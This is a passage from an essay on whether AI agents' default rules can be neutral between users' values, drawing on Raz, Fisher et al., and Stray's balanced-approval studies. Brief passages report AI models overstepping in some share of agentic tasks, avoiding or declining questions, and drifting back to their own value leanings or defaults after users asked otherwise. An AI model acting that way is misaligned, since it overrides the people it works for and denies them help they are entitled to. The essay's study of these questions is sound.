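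In another example, a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's revised Spec, the model checks first and orders the cake only if she makes clear that she is overriding her earlier instruction, even though OpenAI's rule that later instructions supersede earlier ones would seem to favour the cake. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more firmly. His proposal suits someone who sees a good life as one of self-discipline, while OpenAI's suits someone who thinks her present wishes should take priority once she has considered them.

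Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model that relied on good character would fill a gap by judgement, which is again closest to guessing what the user wants. The risk is that a virtuous assistant may also have its own views about generosity. If it kept the donation because a considerate person would, it would rely on a conception of the good, even though it might reach the same result by noticing that this user has always cared about the charity. Rules are easier for outsiders to examine than character, but a rule that tells a model to understand what people value also depends on judgement.

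OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. The Spec and Claude's constitution are also addressed to a model, and the harness around the model has a large effect of its own. Even someone who had read all of Claude's constitution would need to know which product Sonnet 4.6 was running in to tell whether it was likely to overstep in 1% of tasks or 28%.

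## Degrees of neutrality, and whether a non-neutral default imposes values

No fallback rule described so far is neutral in every sense between the saver and the giver. A developer could accept this and still argue that some rules are more neutral than others. Joseph Raz, a perfectionist who opposed state neutrality, wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

Raz is awkward to cite in support of this reply. According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), he held that a state can neither achieve neutrality between conceptions of the good nor approximate it. For Raz, a neutral party helps or hinders both sides of a conflict equally, and acts as it does because the effect is equal. His example was Uruguay, which had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both armies that only one of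 them lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering that army, Uruguay had to send it to stay neutral. But most people would say that sending military supplies to one side during a war breaks neutrality. Whether Uruguay stayed neutral therefore depends on the baseline for judging help and hindrance, and Raz thought there were always several baselines and no rational grounds for choosing between them.

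Raz's two claims are compatible. Once somebody has fixed a baseline, it makes sense to ask how far a policy departs from equal help. People who disagree about the baseline may also disagree about which of two policies is closer to neutral.

People who compare degrees of neutrality also need to agree on a measure. Iwasa imagines three citizens who want −4, 1 and 6 units of some good. If the state supplies 1 unit, the second citizen gets exactly what she wants and the other two are each 5 units away. No amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, which nobody wants. This is true if we compare the distances as ratios, because 1,004, 999 and 994 are almost the same. But if we subtract one distance from another, supplying 1,000 units is less neutral than supplying 1, because the largest difference is 10 units instead of 5. Anyone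 who calls one rule more neutral than another therefore has to say how they are measuring, and should probably exclude rules that treat people equally only because they serve everyone badly.

### Eight approximations

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues apply Raz's remark about degrees to AI systems that answer political questions. They argue that full neutrality is impossible because the ideal favours values such as tolerance, because the moderate view between left and right is also a political position, and because staying out of a dispute helps the stronger side. They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The point about staying out counts against both an AI that always recommends the middle course and one that recommends nothing, but the point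 about moderate views counts only against the first.

They then propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four concern a single answer, three concern a whole system, and one concerns the range of systems people can choose from.

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Answer | Avoidance | It gives related information instead | The reply may confuse or frustrate her |
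| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Answers are long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still sway her |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone alike | It cannot adapt to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's outlook | It may reinforce her biases |
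| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives users, and none does well on all five. Some also conflict, such as uniform neutrality, which requires a system to ignore who is asking, and reflective neutrality, which requires it to find out. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend keeping such conflicting measures side by side, because each captures what some people mean by neutrality. This is good advice for evaluating a system, but a developer whose agent has to do one thing or the other still needs to choose.

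Avoidance can have the same problem as the status quo rule. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a system might reply that the current share is 30 percent. Fisher and colleagues point out that a reader could take this as an endorsement of that share.

The researchers also tested which techniques were being used by models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since overtaken these four. The researchers first decided that a model should answer questions about voting procedures and universal rights directly, refuse harmful requests, and give a range of views on matters of political opinion.

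GPT-4o came closest to these standards, giving a range of views on 99.3 percent of the opinion questions and refusing all 30 harmful requests. R1 took a side without acknowledging it on 20.8 percent of the opinion questions, and Llama did so on 8.1 percent. R1 also did not refuse 83 percent of the harmful requests. GPT-4o's result should be treated with some caution because it also labelled the answers, and human reviewers agreed with the labels on 75 percent of a small sample.

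Claude was the most cautious model. On universal rights, it gave several points of view 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 percent. The researchers wanted models to present several views on questions of opinion, but they counted this against Claude here because they had decided that these rights were not open to dispute. Most people would probably agree with that decision. But someone has to decide what is open to dispute before anyone can measure neutrality, and that decision isn't neutral towards people who reject the rights.

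### Equal approval

Another approach is to let people on opposing sides judge the answer. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that on a controversial topic, an AI should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval and models it on Wikipedia's policy that the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

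Stray rejects the simpler aim of leaving everyone's opinions unchanged. A developer could train a model to do this, but the model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change somebody's mind. He compares such a model to a robot that resists every change in its surroundings because its designer penalised side effects.

The definition can be made exact. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest value of

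|s₁ − s₂|.

The frontier excludes answers like Iwasa's 1,000 units, which is equal only because it suits nobody. If the frontier includes an answer that both sides approve of equally, ratios and differences no longer conflict, because that answer ranks first on both measures.

In May 2026, Stray, David Yang, Steven Luo and colleagues published a large test of this definition, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each question, one from each side's perspective and one with a paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale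 from 0 to 1, and the number of issues on which each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it came closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
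| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

People on opposite sides of an issue could often approve of the same answer. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10 percent lower than its approval of answers written from its own perspective. This is encouraging for companies that fear losing customers by being even-handed.

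The averages hide large differences between issues. Grok's usual answers were almost perfectly balanced on average, but they leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. On abortion, the balanced answer lowered conservatives' approval by 26 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant, writing about school vouchers, said there "are not two sides of this coin".

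People's approval of a model may also fail to show whether it has influenced them. In the experiment described in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three language models discussed dilemmas with people without recommending anything, and left the decision to them. Participants' values still shifted temporarily in the same direction, towards a more personal focus, and their favourable ratings of the models did not reflect this. Stray would not count every such shift as bias, because good arguments ought to persuade people, but approval ratings cannot show whether good arguments caused the shift.

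Another objection is that giving unequal groups equal weight preserves the stronger group's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that weaker groups are often minorities, which gain from having as much weight as the majority. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is stronger. These replies are convincing for a source of information that everyone should be able to trust, but less so when someone has to lose money or a service.

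### From answers to actions

Several of Fisher and colleagues' techniques have counterparts for an agent that is unsure which subscriptions to cancel. In refusal, the agent abandons the instruction. In output transparency, it acts and tells the user whose preferences the choice suits. Reflective neutrality corresponds to a tailored default. Reasonable pluralism has no direct counterpart, because a written answer can present each side, but an agent can't both keep a donation and cancel it.

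The nearest equivalent is a compromise. Suppose the saver wants to cancel both the €20 donation and the €17 music plan, the giver wants to keep both, and a developer wants to treat the two users alike. The table measures each user's loss by the monthly price of the payments that the agent handles against her wishes.

| What the agent does | Saver's loss | Giver's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels both | €0 | €37 | €37 |
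| Keeps both | €37 | €0 | €37 |
| Cancels only the music | €20 | €17 | €3 |
| Cancels only the donation | €17 | €20 | €3 |

All four options are on the Pareto frontier, because any change that helps one user hurts the other. Making their losses as equal as possible means choosing one of the compromises, which leaves both users with something they didn't want. The balanced political answers worked because most people did not much mind reading a paragraph they disagreed with, but there is no reason to expect users to be as tolerant of a half-finished cancellation.

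The calculation also gives no reason to prefer either compromise, although the first takes music from the brother and the second takes money from the charity. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that respecting a plurality of values is particularly important for agents, because agents often represent the interests of several parties. Perhaps the brother and the charity should count as sides too.

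Stray and colleagues suggest a method for deciding who counts as a side. If k positions are to represent n people, every like-minded group of at least n/k people should have its view included. With 1,000 people and four positions, a group of 250 would qualify. But someone must first decide who the 1,000 people are. If they are all users, the method leaves out the brother. If they include everyone a cancellation affects, the people the charity helps might outnumber the donors and gain a large say over the donors' money. Few people would accept that, because the user is entitled to decide what to do with her own income. So equal approval can't replace a view about who is entitled to decide what.

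The method may work better if people judge the rule rather than the outcome. Savers and givers might both approve of "ask me before stopping a payment that benefits somebody else", because it takes a minute of the saver's time and protects the giver's donation. A developer could test this by showing users a report of what the agent did under each rule and asking whether they found it fair. The test would still leave out non-users, but it would be better evidence than the developer's guess about what users find acceptable.

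### Whether choosing is imposing

A developer could also concede that its defaults are not neutral, but deny that it is therefore imposing its values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that people may experience the values behind an assistant as an imposition, especially if its developers' commitments are not widely shared. The same concern could apply to fallback rules.

1. Every fallback rule favours some ends over others.
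2. The developer chooses the rule.
3. So the developer imposes its values on users.

The first premise is plausible, and the second is true at least of rules that the developer knows about and keeps. But the conclusion does not follow, partly because a rule can favour ends that its developer does not share. Suppose everyone at the company gives generously to charity, but they choose a log-in test because it is easy to apply. Their rule favours savers, even though they do not share savers' values.

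The argument also needs a definition of imposing. The simplest would be that anyone who chooses a rule that favours some ends imposes those ends on the people it affects. By that definition, Patten's town imposed softball on the cricketers by letting every group sign up for the field. If every possible choice is an imposition, the fact that a particular rule imposes some ends is no reason to choose a different rule.

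Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two more demanding meanings. Imposing values could mean giving some people illegitimate authority over others, or coercing people illegitimately. They think the charge of coercion is more promising, but point out that a critic would have to show that an AI's alignment can really coerce its users and that the coercion would be illegitimate. Legitimacy is a problem, they explain, because reasonable people disagree about which values are right. If we knew for certain, a developer could justify its rule by appealing to those values. Since we don't, it needs some other justification, such as having given the people affected a say.

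Republican political philosophers focus on domination, or subjection to somebody's unchecked power. Lovett and Whitfield argue that a weak form of perfectionism is compatible with freedom from domination. If so, a developer might favour some ends without dominating anyone, provided its users had enough control. But even a perfectly neutral rule would leave users dominated if the developer could replace it without telling them.

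These accounts suggest a more plausible missing premise: a developer imposes a value on users through a default if it chose the default because of that value, users can't easily avoid the result, and the developer can't justify the default on grounds they accept.

### Rules that users can see and change

Suppose the agent tells its user, "I keep payments that benefit other people unless you say otherwise," and lets her change this setting. If she reads the message and leaves the setting alone, it is hard to say that anyone has imposed generosity on her. OpenAI gave a similar reply to a study of political slant in AI models. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reported the company as saying that users can customise ChatGPT.

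Critics can answer that few people change defaults, as the pension studies showed. This objection is weaker if people keep a rule because they are content with it than if they never noticed it. Some settings are also harder to change than they look. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes how the exercise app Strava introduced AI comments that users couldn't turn off, and how other products make people take extra steps to remove AI features. A developer that relies on users' freedom to change a rule therefore has to make it easy to change.

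Being able to state a different preference also frees a user from a default only if the agent follows it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations in which one model played a user who pressed for a particular value, such as security, and another was the assistant. All three assistants they tested leaned towards self-direction over security, and towards concern for others over personal power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the simulated user pressed for its opposite. The assistant often ended up favouring whichever value matched its original leaning, and steering that seemed successful early on often faded or reversed within a few turns. The study used older open models and simulated users, and it measured the models' internal states, not their actions. But in the household-robot experiment, too, models often kept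 to their defaults after a user had asked for something else.

These effects are more serious when a default reaches many people. Suppose 300,000 users want to keep a donation that their agents cancel by default, and one in ten changes the setting in time. The agents then cancel the other 270,000 users' donations against their wishes. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that when a few developers nudge whole populations, their influence has "no clear precedent and no established governance framework". It also acknowledges that AI advice can widen people's options by giving them expertise they could not otherwise afford.

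A choice can affect many users without being imposed on them, just as a popular cookbook influences millions of dinners though nobody has to buy it. The charge of imposition is stronger when people have no good alternative, for instance because one company controls the market or every company's agent follows the same rule. This is a reason to want the diversity of systems that Fisher and colleagues describe. Steingrüber and Baum also call for safeguards against AI monopolies.

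### Shared reasons and cheap rules

A developer can also choose a rule for reasons that its users share. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. "Never destroy the only copy of someone's photos without asking" is a good candidate. It favours people who keep things over people who clear them out, and a user who regards her old photos as clutter may pay €10 for another month of backup. But she can see why a company that doesn't know her would choose the rule, and she might choose it herself for an agent serving strangers.

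Iwasa would object that this justification isn't neutral either. He argues that principles based on common ground still favour people whose main beliefs are the shared ones. This would be a problem for a developer who claimed to stand outside all values, but downstream neutrality doesn't require that claim. Fisher and colleagues also concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on particular values such as tolerance. The greater difficulty is that shared reasons don't settle every case. They can justify protecting the photos, but the saver and the giver may have no shared reason that settles what to do with the donation. If the developer only imagines what its users would endorse, it may also mistake its own reasons for theirs.

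Rules chosen to save money raise a different complaint. Suppose a developer has its agent check only log-in records, because each further check would cost the developer a cent. The developer has no opinion about whether people should give to charity, so it is not imposing one. If a user loses her photos because the agent never opened the backup, she can fairly accuse the developer of carelessness, or of putting its own money before her interests. That may be worse than imposing a value on her, but it is a different wrong, and fixing it requires a better check rather than a more neutral one.

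### People who never agreed

None of these replies addresses complaints from people who are not users. The brother has little to complain about if his sister wants to stop paying for his music. If she doesn't want to stop, he loses a gift because of someone else's rule, but she has a stronger complaint against the developer than he does.

The gym member in Melbourne who lost a place on the waiting list has a much stronger complaint. The agent took away a place that belonged to that person under the gym's rules. "Imposition" is a natural word for this, even though nobody at the developer valued queue-jumping. The agent's action was wrong because it interfered with somebody else's place, and the developer's values had little to do with it. A developer could forbid its agents to interfere in this way without being neutral about how its users should live.

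### Defaults chosen for ethical reasons

Some people would abandon neutrality and choose defaults by ethical argument. Advocates for animals, for example, point out that AI assistants often suggest meat or fish when someone asks for a quick dinner idea without mentioning a diet. They say this default has moral consequences and looks neutral because it is familiar. They would have the assistant suggest a plant-based meal, explain why, and switch to meat for anyone who asked. Some would go further and train models to reflect the balance of opinion among ethicists.

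Their case rests on more than the developer's taste. Neutrality between conceptions of the good has never required a state to be neutral about injuring other people, and someone who thinks factory farming is a grave injustice will class it with theft rather than with the choice between cricket and softball. Animals are also the clearest example of third parties who can't complain or change a setting. An opponent who replies that the assistant should leave the matter to its users assumes that animals' interests do not limit what users may choose, which is the point in dispute.

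The proposal also avoids some of the usual objections to promoting the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeremy Waldron's complaint that a government that deliberately alters people's options manipulates them and insults them by treating them as unable to make their own moral decisions. Sher replied that every government shapes its citizens' preferences and incentives whether it means to or not, so doing so on purpose need not reduce their autonomy further. This reply answers the worry about autonomy better than the worry about insult, because whether a policy is insulting depends on the government's intention. But the proposed default is mainly meant to protect animals, not to improve the user's life, so it does not assume that she is bad at running it. Some of its supporters nevertheless accept the label "paternalism".

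Critics can still object to giving a company this role. Ronald Dworkin thought that people's ethical surroundings should grow out of millions of free decisions, not from majorities "imposing their decisions on everyone". A handful of companies would have an even weaker claim to shape those surroundings than the political majorities he was writing about. Relying on ethicists doesn't remove the problem, because, as Steingrüber and Baum note, experts may have biases that put some groups at a disadvantage, and reasonable people disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. A public vote has difficulties too, since the theorem that large electorates tend to be right assumes that people judge independently and are right more often than wrong, and it would support a vote among ethicists just as well.

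Other companies could also use the permission. If a company may suggest lentils because it believes that eating meat is wrong, another may discourage donations to causes it considers harmful, and a third may favour the teachings of its founder's church. An animal advocate can answer that a good argument doesn't become bad because other people will make worse ones, but that won't reassure a user who can't tell which arguments her agent's developer found convincing. Stray and colleagues accept that some AI systems may openly take sides, but argue that the public also needs several systems that people on opposing sides trust.

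The objections have less force against a suggestion than against an action. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets lentil curry can ask for chicken before she starts cooking. If she tells her agent to order food for eight guests and lentil curry arrives an hour before dinner, her right to change the default helps her much less. The donation falls in between. Suppose the agent says, "I kept your donation because our company thinks giving matters. Shall I cancel it?" The developer is promoting a conception of the good, but the saver knows it and can easily stop the next payment. The developer chose the rule that checks only log-in records without any view about giving, but under that rule the giver may not find out that her donation has ended until the charity writes to ask why.
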